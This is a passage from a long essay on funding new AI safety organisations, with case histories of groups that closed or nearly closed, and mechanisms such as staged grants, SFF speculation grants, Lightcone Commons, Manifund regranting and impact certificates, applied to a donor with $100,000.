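Hobbhahn made a more general case for funding untested groups. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of them failed, because their staff, many of whom would otherwise not be working on AI safety, would learn useful skills and could then join other organizations. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, and said he would give Hoogland's research more than $500,000. He said this before Timaeus was announced, so at least some people who knew the subject could see its promise early. Hobbhahn acknowledged that he was biased because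 he had just started an organization himself.

### Eleven groups from one incubator

A complete list of groups, made before anyone knows how they will turn out, is better evidence than a list of successes. Catalyze, which runs an incubator for new AI safety organizations in London, published such a list for its winter 2024–25 program. The eleven groups ranged from a company building tamper-proof boxes for AI chips to a nonprofit protecting whistleblowers. Nine of them sought a total of about $5 million. A $100,000 donation could fully fund the smallest version of the plan at only three of the nine.

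A few organizations already had backers. TamperSec, the chip security company, had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several startup programs. Luthien, which builds tools for controlling AI models that may be working against their users, had a seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A Manifund regrantor added $20,000 in April 2025.

Lyra Research wanted $100,000 to spend six months building AI agents that could do safety research. Its founder, Ronak Mehta, expected that within those six months agents would be able to do most of the engineering and research then being done. In January 2025 he and Jacques Thibodeau, another founder in the program with a similar plan, started Coordinal Research together. It stopped work in 2026, so at most nine of the eleven groups can still be operating as Catalyze introduced them. A donor who wanted an exact count would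 have to contact the founders, because a website can stay up long after the staff have left.

Coordinal Research (2026), Mehta's postmortem of his company, reports that he and Thibodeau spent much of early 2025 applying to four funders without success. In April an investor who had earlier turned them both down reversed that decision, and the company raised $125,000. Manifund records another $15,000 from regrantors that month. This sounded like a lot to the founders, but more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and the rest pays two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. Thibodeau left in October, and a second cofounder joined and left by the end of January 2026.

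Mehta then made a last attempt to convince Coefficient Giving. He spent about $30,000 on computing to improve his system's results on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. Over a month, its average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches a reference solution. This was the company's first strong public result, about ten months after its first investment. But a friend who tried his app couldn't work out how to use it. In February, Mehta decided to continue only if someone funded him. In April, after months of discussions, Coefficient Giving turned down his $1 million budget because he lacked research experience.

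That may well have been the right decision. Mehta writes that newer AI models already match or beat his benchmark results, and that Anthropic's Claude Code made an early version of his system obsolete. He also thinks that large AI companies will build most tools of this kind anyway, faster than a small outside group can. A donor who had given Lyra its $100,000 at the start might have paid for six months of work that soon stopped mattering.

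His experience also bears on how large a pilot should be. He suspects that small grants may do net harm when they keep a group running but don't give it enough to do its work. In the worked example, too, a token gift to a group that needed much more was worse than none. But he wishes he had run the benchmark six to ten months earlier. A $30,000 gift for the benchmark alone, in the spring or summer of 2025, might have given other funders something to judge while his system was still ahead of the commercial ones, or it might equally have shown him that he should stop.

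### Groups that ran out of money

Coordinal had little track record for most of its existence. Four other groups had been active for years when they ran short of money.

| Group | Record when money ran short | What is known of funders' reasons | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support, paused in 2023 | Several years of coaching, a newsletter and other help for newcomers | Its main prospective funder was itself short of money | The founder had burned out |
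| Arkose, closed in 2025 | 311 calls with experienced researchers and engineers | Little or no feedback | None reported |
| Center for AI Policy, closed in 2025 | Two years of work, with 406 meetings in Congress | Doubts about the group and about the risks of lobbying | Hasty hiring and internal disagreement |
| Apart Research, survived an emergency in 2025 | Dozens of research events and a series of papers | One funder was short of money and found the request too large | It had counted on that grant |

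AI Safety Support ran out of money while it waited for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. A few weeks before it announced its pause, its founder spoke to a donor who could have funded the group for a year. The donor hesitated because the fund hadn't decided, and assumed that the fund had plenty of money and must have some concern about the group. Days after the announcement, the founder learned that the fund had delayed because it was low on money. If the application had been below its normal standard, the fund would already have rejected it.

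This closely resembles the model in which two impressed donors each take the other's waiting as a bad sign. Manifund calls this habit "funder chicken". The donor could have avoided the mistake by asking the fund why it hadn't decided.

The founder was also burned out and by then didn't want to run the group through another round of fundraising, even if the application succeeded. So a gift might have funded one more year, or given the group time to find a successor. The founder went on to start Ashgro, which handles money and administration for groups that aren't charities themselves. By October 2023 Timaeus was one of its clients.

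Arkose tried to draw experienced machine learning researchers and engineers into AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 of them. It found more than half by writing to researchers who had published at leading conferences. Arkose reports that 78 percent of those who gave feedback said their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 percent gave feedback, so the favorable answers came from about 41 percent of everyone it called.

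People also gave this feedback immediately after the call, when they could report an intention but not a change of job. In the comments on the closing announcement, a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research. A skeptical funder would want to know this, and Arkose couldn't have found out by making a hundred more calls with the same feedback form. Following up a year later with the people from the first few months would have cost much less than those extra calls.

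In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder of this kind of work and several minor ones. It could only guess why they declined, and suggested they might have feared that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. Another reader thought Arkose had been doing a good job and that nobody else was doing the same work. The funders may have had good private reasons for refusing. A small donor can't tell whether they did, but could have asked Arkose for permission to call ten of the 311 people.

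The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws, including a licensing system for advanced AI. It held 406 meetings, gave eight briefings to more than 150 congressional staff, and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. A former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much good this had done. The group was building relationships that might have been useful in a crisis or when a major bill came up, but it closed before either happened.

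The group also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The former employee at first blamed the closure mainly on funders' reluctance to support lobbying, but gave the group's own failings more weight after talking to people who knew the funders. Nobody in those conversations thought the group had done more harm than good.

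The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed the group more than once. Other funders worried that poor advocacy could use up lawmakers' limited attention, turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lead to bad laws that last for decades. A funder with these worries would see 406 meetings as a reason for concern unless the advocates in them were very good, so more evidence of activity would have done little to change that funder's mind.

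A donor whose money was already in a donor-advised fund might also have been unable to help the Center for AI Policy. It was a type of American nonprofit that may lobby heavily but can't offer donors a tax deduction, and many donor-advised funds and foundations can't give to such groups. Individual donors therefore have more influence, provided they have kept some money outside a fund.

### An emergency appeal that worked, in part

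Apart Research runs weekend research hackathons and helps the best participants turn their projects into papers. Coefficient Giving first funded Apart in 2022, with $130,050 for four hackathons, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. In January 2025, it gave another $161,280 for monthly hackathons. Both grants were for these events, while Apart's wider budget depended on several other funders.

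In June 2025 Apart Research announced that it needed to raise $954,800 within three weeks to fund eight staff and their programs for a year. It had expected the money to come from the Long-Term Future Fund, because Apart had done better than its previous grant from the fund required. Apart says the grantmaker who handled its application ranked it second among all the applications on their list, but the fund had too little money for a request of that size. Apart also blamed slow decisions and limited engagement from Coefficient Giving.

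The appeal had raised $619,921 when it closed in July, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). That was 65 percent of the target, enough for just under eight months of planned spending. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a regranting budget at Manifund, gave $100,000, about a sixth of the total. So a gift the size of the donor's can matter a great deal even to an organization with a long list of results, if it comes when a larger funder has dropped out.

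Apart Research survived, but it was smaller. Its chief executive, Esben Kran, became chairman and stayed on as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. He also began building a for-profit sister organization. By November 2025 Apart Research was down to about four full-time staff and was about to hold its largest hackathon yet, with more than 1,000 participants. By its own count, it had run 45 hackathons since it began, participants in its fellowship had written 22 peer-reviewed papers, and 30 people had been placed in jobs at more than 20 organizations.

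It's hard to say how much of this the appeal saved. Some of those people would have entered the field another way, and the 30 placements are a small share of more than 5,000 hackathon participants, most of whom Apart never meant to take beyond the hackathons. Coefficient Giving may have thought the hackathons were worth funding but the rest of the budget wasn't. Still, Apart nearly shut down even though at least one funder rated its record highly.

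### How long the groups lasted

None of these groups closed in its first year. Coordinal lasted just over a year, Arkose made calls for 18 months, and the Center for AI Policy worked for about two years. The young group in the example would run out of money at roughly the same age as Arkose was when it closed.

In the worked example, the danger of waiting was that the group might close before it had a record, but in these histories groups more often closed after they had one. AI Safety Support and Apart already had results and needed a donor who was ready to act on them. Arkose and the Center for AI Policy needed different evidence, which another year of the same work would not have produced. A donor who plans to wait should therefore decide in advance how quickly they can give once the results are in, and tell the group what results would count.

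The pattern is partly an illusion, however. A group that never raises its first grant has no staff to lay off and no supporters to notify, so it rarely announces that it has closed. Lyra might have disappeared this way if the investor who first said no hadn't reconsidered. Founders who fail seldom write an account as frank as Mehta's, while funders are eager to tell the stories of those who succeed. A donor can partly correct for this by asking a funder what became of every group it backed in a given year.

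Hobbhahn's claim that failed groups cost little also seems less true for founders. Mehta quit his job as a machine learning engineer to enter the field, and at one point was spending $5,000 a month of his own money while he waited for funders to decide. He says he learned a lot, but he is now pessimistic about starting new organizations under the current funding system. If other capable founders reach the same conclusion, donors who wait for track records will have fewer groups to choose from.

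## Ways to fund first and judge later

Mehta spent months applying to funders who wanted to see results first. Some funders have tried to solve this problem by giving a group money before they have made up their minds about it. Their arrangements differ mainly in who bears the loss if the group turns out to be weak and who gets to see how it did.

### Paying in stages

*Staged funding* is money paid in parts, with each later part depending on what the earlier one produced. Venture capital firms routinely work this way. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes investment in start-ups as a series of experiments. Investors can't tell in advance which few companies will earn most of the returns, so they fund a first stage to learn more, then either stop or fund the next one. Because they can stop, it makes sense for them to fund an idea that will probably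 fail.

The first stage has to be small compared with the whole project. Suppose the young group's project costs $100,000 and does no good until it is finished. The donor gives the group a 0.4 chance of being good, so paying for the whole project is worth 4 units, the same as a gift to the older organization. Now suppose the first $25,000 buys a test that good groups pass with probability 0.7 and weak ones with probability 0.3. If the group passes, the donor pays for the rest. If it fails, the remaining $75,000 goes to the older organization and does 3 units of good there. The plan is worth

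0.46 × 6.09 + 0.54 × 3 = 4.42

If the test cost more than about $44,000, staging would add nothing, because finishing the project would do more good than switching even after a failure.

The test also has to be hard enough to distinguish strong groups from weak ones. In the Nigerian business competition, nearly every winner met the targets for the later payments, so meeting them revealed almost nothing about a firm. Coefficient Giving may add $52 million to Resolution's grant, depending on hiring and computing needs. That condition keeps the foundation from paying for staff who are never hired, but it doesn't test the quality of the research.

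A contest is much harsher on grantees. The Laude Institute, a research funder launched by the venture capitalist Andy Konwinski, plans to give eight teams $250,000 each. The teams have six months to develop their projects and then compete for a $10 million, multi-year round. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, objects that this treats science like a start-up accelerator and that the topics lean toward research the industry wants. The institute will learn something about eight teams for $2 million, but six months and a demo day favor projects that look impressive early. Most of the risk falls on the teams, because those that lose may have hired people they can't keep.

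Every stage also takes researchers' time. Bak-Coleman imagines a fellowship that pays one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they spend more research time than the fellowship funds. On a smaller scale, two researchers who spend three weeks of every six months on applications and reports lose more than a tenth of their working time.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) four times, argues that the damage goes further because people who must keep justifying themselves start choosing work that others can easily judge. He recommends unconditional grants to individuals the donor already trusts. He has a personal interest in this advice, since anonymous donors support his own writing on those terms. But the advice is consistent with the earlier calculation,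 in which more evidence had no value to a donor who would fund the group regardless of what the evidence showed.

### When the next stage never comes

A sound project can pass its test and still fail to raise money for the next stage. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this *financing risk* in *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017). An investor who fears that others won't fund a project next year has reason not to fund it now, and the most novel projects suffer most because they need the most rounds of funding. Investors can protect a project by giving it more money at the start, but then they lose much of the benefit of being able to stop funding it later.

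Suppose the donor in the staged example has only the first $25,000, and another funder would have to supply the other $75,000. If that money is certain to come, paying for the test adds 1.42 units of good, compared with 1 unit from giving the $25,000 to the older organization. If it doesn't come, the test achieves nothing. So the donor should pay for the test only if the $75,000 is at least 70 percent likely to come.

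AI safety has had one failure of this kind. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, promised grants freely in 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honor many of the grants.

Another crash could do the same. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asked a few people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One of them passed on an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the field's main funders, both have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would hit them both at once. Another respondent suggested that money might also be worth much less if that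 happened.

A 10 percent risk alone doesn't bring the later money below the 70 percent threshold. The ordinary risk that the next funder says no is much larger, as Arkose and Coordinal found.

### Speculation grants

SFF's main grant round takes six to eight months. For groups that can't wait, SFF has about 40 people it calls Speculators, who can approve a grant within about a week. Each typically has a budget of $400,000. SFF explains on the program's page how it judges them afterward.

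In the fund's example, Alice starts with a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. In the next main round, other evaluators estimate that the grant does as much good as $33,000 spent as well as the round's best dollar. Tallinn, who finances the program, chooses what multiple of these estimates to pay back into the budgets. If he pays three times the estimates, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to recommend. At that rate, a grant a third as good per dollar as the round's best would return her budget to $200,000.

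Tallinn bears the financial risk. If the main round's recommendation is higher than what the group has already received, the fund pays the difference, and if it is lower, the group keeps what it has. Alice never handles the money, but she loses influence and some reputation after a poor grant. The group's reputation can suffer as well.

The system is a weak way to learn because the main round usually comes within months, before the grant has had much time to produce anything. Alice mostly learns whether other evaluators agree with her. An adviser who wanted a bigger budget would back groups those evaluators already like. SFF does let Speculators fund projects the round is unlikely to value, but doing so reduces their own budgets.

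The program began in 2022 with about 20 people and $4 million, and by February 2025 it had about $20 million. This growth shows that Tallinn is satisfied with the program, which is weaker evidence than results would be. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 early grants worth $1.7 million, with a median of $40,000. They went to AI safety researchers, but also to a cave exploration society and several mathematics programs for young people. Forty people each deciding alone will fund more unusual things than a committee would, and the program is partly meant to allow that.

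A speculation grant has also become the usual way into the main round. According to SFF's 2026 announcement, more than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators still faced over 200 applications in 2026. The fund expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, or nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spends more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still found that the process "was clearly breaking down."

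### Four rounds a year

Lightcone Commons, which the team behind LessWrong launched in the summer of 2026, uses the same method with fewer obligations. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a funding round every three months. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and they receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them. The platform takes another 3 percent.

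Each funder ranks the projects or evaluators they want to support and states how much they would give each one before moving on to the next. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose the donor with $100,000 and a foundation with $10 million both want the young group to get $100,000. The donor pays about $1,000 and the foundation pays the rest. If nobody else wants to fund the group, the donor can pay the whole sum.

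This addresses one reason donors wait for each other. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out that investors like to go first because early shares are cheap, while charitable funders like to go last because other people's gifts leave them more money for their own priorities. Under the split, a small donor saves very little by waiting within a round, though donors can still skip a whole round to see how a group does. Funders can also withdraw until the end of the round, when everyone locks in their decisions together. Anyone who then fails to pay within two months can't take part again.

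Three months can still be a long time to wait. On the published schedule, a group applying in early December has missed the deadline for January's decisions and would hear in April. The young group could try once more in July before its money ran out in August. For urgent cases, a funder can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round also chooses that project, the $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. If the round doesn't choose it, the money isn't returned, though Habryka encourages funders to refund part of it for near misses.

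The first round's decisions came out only this autumn, so nobody can yet tell whether the grants were good. Habryka's team helped build the software behind more than $100 million of earlier grants, which is evidence that funders will use it. Mowshowitz is enthusiastic, but he was an evaluator in the first round and so stood to earn the 2 percent.

### Regrantors and seed circles

Each Manifund regrantor makes the early decision alone, usually in a part of the field they know well. Regrantors have made 331 grants since 2023, including 146 totaling $2 million in the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026. The median grant in that cycle was about $6,500, roughly eight days of the young group's spending. Only four grants reached $100,000, and they made up a quarter of the total.

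Some regrantors informally split their gifts into stages. Between July and December 2025, Joel Becker gave $72,000 in four payments to AI Digest, which explains and demonstrates AI to the public. He could watch its work between payments without asking it to apply to a committee each time.

The donors behind the program bear the financial risk. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund argues that a single decision-maker will take chances that a committee would avoid. It also expects regrantors to give feedback and introductions, which professional grantmakers are often too busy to offer because they have hundreds of grants to manage. Regrants can also be small, whereas Longview Philanthropy rarely considers anything under $200,000. In a later appeal, Manifund adds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone funds the best opportunities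 they know of first.

That argument is plausible, but it implies that a regrantor's tenth idea will be worse than the first. Regrantors also mostly fund people within their own networks, which Manifund encourages. This helps when regrantors know something that foundations don't, but it doesn't help two researchers whom no regrantor has met.

The public evidence is still mostly successes that Manifund itself selected. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) senses a return to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and asks, four years later, which grants from that time did the most harm.

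Manifund's plans for 2026 include testing the regrantors themselves. With $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each, then soon give more to those who chose well. The smaller starting budgets would limit the money lost to a new regrantor's mistakes.

Catalyze Impact, the London incubator, organizes a seed funding circle for donors who want to make their own decisions but share the work. It described rounds of three to six proposals, mostly from its own incubator. Members could choose among them or defer to independent regrantors, and were not obliged to give. New groups were looking for roughly $50,000 to $300,000, so launching one would take four to twenty members giving $15,000 each. The members bear the risk, and Catalyze has an interest in seeing its own graduates funded. What happened to its winter 2024–25 groups is some evidence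 about the incubator, but little evidence about whether circle members choose better than donors acting alone.

| | Usual sum for a group | Time to a decision | Which donors can join | Donor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF speculation grants | $40,000 (median of the early list) | A week at the fastest | Financed by Tallinn | None |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies | Two months after each deadline | Those likely to give $50,000 in a round | 2 to 50 hours |
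| Manifund regranting | $6,500 (median) | Days, if a regrantor is keen | Aimed at those giving $50,000 a year | Little, after choosing a regrantor |
| Catalyze's circle | $50,000 to $300,000 | About two rounds a year | Those able to give $15,000 a year | 2 to 10 hours a round |

### Paying for results afterward

*Retroactive funding* means paying for work after it has succeeded. In principle, this suits a cautious donor well. An investor funds a young group now and receives an *impact certificate*, a claim to the credit for whatever the group achieves. If the work succeeds, the donor buys the certificate at a price that rewards the investor; otherwise, the investor takes the loss.

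The price a donor pays for a successful group's certificate has to cover the investor's losses on groups that fail. Suppose an investor pays $100,000 for a certificate in a group with a 0.3 chance of being good. Such a group will have a visible success 42 percent of the time, so the investor needs about $238,000 per success to break even. At that price, the donor would be buying 5 units of good, or 2.1 units per $100,000, compared with 4 from the older organization.

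The result changes if the investor is better than the donor at spotting good groups. If 70 percent of the groups the investor picks are good, 58 percent of all its picks will have a success. The break-even price falls to $172,000, and the donor gets 4.9 units per $100,000. So certificates are useful to a donor who can recognize results but not promise, provided that somebody else can identify promising groups.

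The blog Astral Codex Ten tried to start such a market with the applications it hadn't funded in one grant round. A wiki entry on the *Survival and Flourishing Fund* (SFF) reproduces the announcement. Anyone could buy shares in a project, and their value would rise or fall with its results. The blog had lined up five potential buyers: SFF, the blog's own next grant round, and three funds that all belonged to EA Funds.

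That market was thin, and for legal reasons any profits had to go to charity, so investors could only hope for more money to give away. This excludes ordinary investors and makes the person taking the early risk another donor. One of the five buyers, the Long-Term Future Fund, later ran short of money and has since closed. An investor who had counted on selling to it would have faced financing risk of their own.

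Buyers would be scarce in any case. A certificate is sold after the good has been done, so buying one does good mainly by encouraging the next investor. Because all donors share that benefit, each has a reason to leave the buying to someone else. A buyer also has to decide what the results were worth. Six researchers who tried this for Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants gave ranges that often disagreed with their own earlier ones.

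SFF avoids most of this because Tallinn both pays for the first grant and decides how much to reward the person who chose it. The reward is influence over his future giving. Manifund similarly describes a regrantor's budget as something like payment for past good work. Nobody has offered Manifund's regrantors $7.6 million for their notional stake in Timaeus, but a donor convinced by that record could give them more money to grant.

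Mowshowitz recommends a looser version without certificates, in which donors fund the next project of people who have already done exceptional work, and give them more latitude than the new proposal alone would justify. One of his examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who appeared to be giving up most of his wealth when he left OpenAI so that he could speak freely about it. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Rewards like this encourage risky work only if people expect them beforehand, and an untested group still needs money for rent in the meantime.

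### Sharing what funders learn

The information a gift produces may mostly benefit other donors, who need some way to see it. Manifund publishes its regrantors' reasons along with the amounts they give. It thinks early public comments by two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. Manifund's *Trace* database gathers records of AI safety grants from public sources. Lightcone Commons shows all applications and almost all evaluations to participating funders before they commit any money, but not to the public.

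The grantmaking.ai project is trying to make much more of this public. Its founders want every organization and independent researcher in the field to have a profile, built from public sources, that they can claim and correct. Groups can add their runway, their fundraising goal and the status of their applications to other funders. Reviewers publish their favorites with reasons, and anyone can comment. In its first round, the project planned to make grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and to publish the applications, reviews and decisions. If the round went well, it hoped to move on to granting about $1 million a month.

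A profile like that might have prevented AI Safety Support's worst misunderstanding, in which a donor took a fund's delay as a sign of doubt. A note that the fund had not yet decided and was short of money would have been enough. Publishing the same facts about itself would take the young group an hour or two.

Open reviews have drawbacks too. A reviewer who expects the applicant to read the review may soften it, as Sempere's reluctance to publish his own judgements suggests. Later reviewers also see what earlier ones wrote, so ten endorsements may reflect only two or three independent opinions. Donors would learn more if reviewers wrote their first assessments before seeing anyone else's.

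Public information also goes out of date. Mowshowitz published long guides to promising nonprofits in 2024 and 2025, but warned that he hadn't had time to investigate all of them seriously. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), he says he hasn't had time to renew the guide this season. A donor using the 2025 guide should at least ask each group how much money it still needs.

### Using these with $100,000

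The donor could split the gift, for example by giving $25,000 now for one experiment with a result due by May, then deciding whether to give the other $75,000. The young group has money until August 2027, so the first payment only needs to fund the experiment. With both payments, the group could operate until December 2027. The donor would get five months of evidence instead of twelve, but wouldn't have to hope that somebody else keeps the group open. Anthropic's employees should also be able to sell their shares around May, so a good result would arrive in time to show them.

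Telling the group about the second payment now would help. A donor who promises $75,000 on a stated condition pays nothing if the group fails to meet it, and the two researchers can show the promise to other funders in the meantime. The condition should be one that both sides can check, such as another laboratory reproducing the result, and that the donor is not sure the group will meet.

Some promises depend on other donors instead. SFF makes matching pledges, for example giving $2 for every $1 a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit. A $10,000 gift to a group with an unused pledge on those terms brings it $30,000. But if two donors each promise to give once the other has given, neither will give unless one agrees to go first or both commit together through a system like Lightcone Commons.

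Mowshowitz objects to donors who give only when a group would otherwise close, because this rewards groups for putting their best work at risk. Under such a rule, the two researchers would do better to spend their reserves and then appeal for help. Making funding conditional on results doesn't create that incentive.

A donor who would rather not judge research can fund a regrantor. Manifund lets donors choose the regrantor and asks for 5 percent toward its costs. A $100,000 donation would leave $95,000, enough for about seven grants at Manifund's 2025 average of about $13,700. Seven grants are too few to show whether the regrantor has skill, so the donor has to choose based on what the person funded before and why. The donor could ask the regrantor which three grants they most regret.

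Lightcone Commons would also accept a donor of this size. Habryka suggests spending about 10 hours if the donor doesn't yet know which evaluators to trust, and 50 if the donor wants to choose projects directly. Lightcone Commons' nonprofit can sponsor individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, so money in a donor-advised fund may be able to reach an independent researcher. Before giving anything, the donor can read the applications, including the young group's if it has applied.
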